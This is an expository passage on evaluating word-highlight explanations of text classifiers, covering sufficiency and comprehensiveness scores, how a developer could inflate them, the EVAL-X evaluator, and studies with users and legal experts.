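Kamp and colleagues tested whether a good (low) sufficiency score identifies words that are informative on their own. They used four networks of similar size to compute the score for words that people had marked in six datasets. They reasoned that if low scores indicated informative highlights, the networks should label the texts with low scores correctly more often.

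Kamp and colleagues found signs of the opposite. In most comparisons, the networks were right more often on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The difference was 62 percentage points for the BERT classifier trained with human highlights on unfamiliar topics. But for ModernBERT, a newer network, it was 1 point on one task and −7 on another. They conclude that the score captures the impact of the unmarked context, not the absolute strength of the marked words, and suggest calling it "contextual impact".

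The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score is based on the probability of the correct label. A score of 0.6 is possible only if the network gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, which means its prediction is correct. High scores and correct predictions would therefore tend to occur together whatever effect the context had.

The toy example supports their conclusion more directly. In a review whose only scored word is "sturdy", the highlight "sturdy" has a sufficiency score of 0. If the reviewer adds "expensive" and "flimsy", the same highlight's score becomes −0.22. "Sturdy" still contributes 3 to the sum and still gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 by itself, so the whole change comes from the added words. Sufficiency scores are therefore useful for comparing highlights of the same text under the same model, but differences in scores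 across texts partly reflect differences between the texts.

### How to inflate the scores

The scores also depend on how the model responds to fragments, and a developer can manipulate those responses. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes an extra network that recognises whether the input is a full text, a highlight or the text left after removing a highlight. Full texts go to the original classifier. For the other inputs, the system gives the corresponding label a probability of 1 if the input is a highlight and 0 if it is leftover text.

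This trick greatly improves the scores without changing the labels or highlights for complete texts. When the highlight was the tenth of each film review with the highest attention weights, the trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. When the highlighted words were chosen at random, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65. The best ordinary method tested reached 0.38 without the trick.

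Such a system is unlikely to arise by accident. The experiment matters most where developers compete on the score or train a model to maximize it, because they can raise the score without improving the highlights. It also exposes a weakness of verification, since a predictor with this extra network would confirm almost any highlight, including a random one. A reader therefore has to trust that the predictor processes fragments the same way as full texts.

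### Judging highlights with another model

Running the original predictor on the highlights is also a poor test if it has learned a code from its selector. For example, the selector might mark the first word of a text for "positive" and the first two for "negative". The predictor can then get the right label by counting the highlighted words, which makes the highlights appear sufficient.

A developer could train a new model on the highlights and measure its accuracy. Jethani and colleagues point out that this method, known as ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), can fail in the same way, because the new model can learn the code too.

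Their alternative, EVAL-X, never trains on the selector's highlights. For each training text, a program hides each word with a probability of one half, regardless of what the text contains, and the model learns to predict the correct label from the rest. It therefore can't learn a code in which the number or position of the visible words signals the label, and "Nice" and "Nice design" both suggest a positive review. A developer runs EVAL-X on the highlights and compares its accuracy with the system's. A sharp drop suggests that the predictor was relying on such a code.

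Jethani and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with several systems, including L2X and their own REAL-X. L2X had marked a single pixel in each image. INVASE is another method that trains its selector and predictor together.

| System | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so the pixels L2X selected contained almost no usable evidence apart from their position. REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because its predictor, like EVAL-X, trains on random masks.

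EVAL-X is less effective against a dominant selector. In the invented collection of film reviews, 55% of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but so are 18 of the 20 where the selector marks the word. EVAL-X would learn the 55% rate and still output "negative", the more probable label. On those 20 reviews, it would be 90% accurate, just like the system's predictor. A developer would have to compare their probabilities to detect the influence of "Iran".

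Someone who can query EVAL-X can also defeat it deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a selector that searches for any single word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. EVAL-X's output then always matches the system's, even though the selector chose the label before it chose the word.

EVAL-X is also rarely trained on very short highlights. In a 20-word text, random hiding leaves exactly one word visible about once in 52,000 tries. The objection about unfamiliar inputs therefore applies to EVAL-X too, though less strongly than to a classifier trained only on full texts.

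EVAL-X estimates what the marked words indicate about the correct label, without running the classifier that the highlight is supposed to explain. It can show that the words are poor evidence for the label, but not that the classifier relied on them.

### Whether people can follow the selection

In the synonym experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the highlights of two select-then-predict systems often changed although the label stayed the same. To keep the replacements harmless, the researchers had BERT propose 30 words that would fit in place of the original and kept only those that a lexical database listed as synonyms. People who checked 100 of the new sentences judged that 91 had the same sentiment as before and that the same highlight would still be adequate in all 91. Most of the changes were small. A single word entered or left the highlight in 21.4% of all cases for one system and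 25.5% for the other.

An unstable highlight can still be honest, because the selector marked different words after the replacement and the predictor received those words. A post-hoc program may likewise highlight "strong" in one version of a review and "sturdy" in the next, when either word is sufficient. But the instability misleads readers who use one highlight to predict what the system will mark in similar texts.

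The user study measured this kind of understanding directly. The graduate students got 45 of 80 pairs right, and random guessing would score at least that high about one time in six. They had no description of the selector's rule, so the result does not show how well people would do if they were told a rule such as "the fewest words that give the same label". Repeating the study with such a rule disclosed would test whether knowing it helps.

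Users' ability to predict a system does not show that its highlights are honest, either. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests of this ability may fail to detect dominant selectors. Users could learn that a system marks "disappointed" in negative reviews and correctly predict its next highlight without suspecting that "Iran" determined the label.

### A test with legal experts

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked lawyers to assess highlights from a classifier that used the text of a case to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The classifier's F1 score was 0.77.

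They compared two post-hoc selection methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC is the mask-optimizing method of Brinner and Zarrieß. ISR scores the words in each text in several ways and keeps the highlight that performs best in a test on the classifier. The table gives rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 |
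| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 |

For ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, a legal expert marked the passages they thought supported this outcome. A second expert saw only the extracts chosen by the first expert, MaRC and ISR, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. MaRC's extracts failed on both counts in seven cases, and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long connected passages. These used fewer words in total than MaRC's extracts, and the second expert found them far more sufficient.

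Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's "reasons" differ substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong faithfulness scores. Ten cases assessed by one expert are a small basis for a general conclusion. More importantly, a lawyer can tell whether a passage would justify a legal conclusion, but not whether a neural network used it. As DeYoung and colleagues explain, agreement with people measures plausibility and does not show that the model relied on the marked words.

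The lawyers' rejection of the extracts is therefore consistent with two situations. If the classifier responds to pieces of dates, the highlights are accurate, and the classifier is unfit to advise a court. If it responds to facts that the highlights omit, the selection method is at fault. Only tests on the classifier can distinguish the two situations.

Those tests gave mixed results. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.58 when it ran on MaRC's extracts alone, so MaRC often failed to preserve the label even though it had the best sufficiency score. Extracts chosen by attention weights reached an F1 score of 0.73 despite a poor sufficiency score of 0.26. When Namazov and colleagues removed the marked words and retrained the classifier, attention weights again did better than both MaRC and ISR. To find out whether the classifier also used the passages that the human expert had marked,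 a developer would have to run it on those passages alone and on the text without them.
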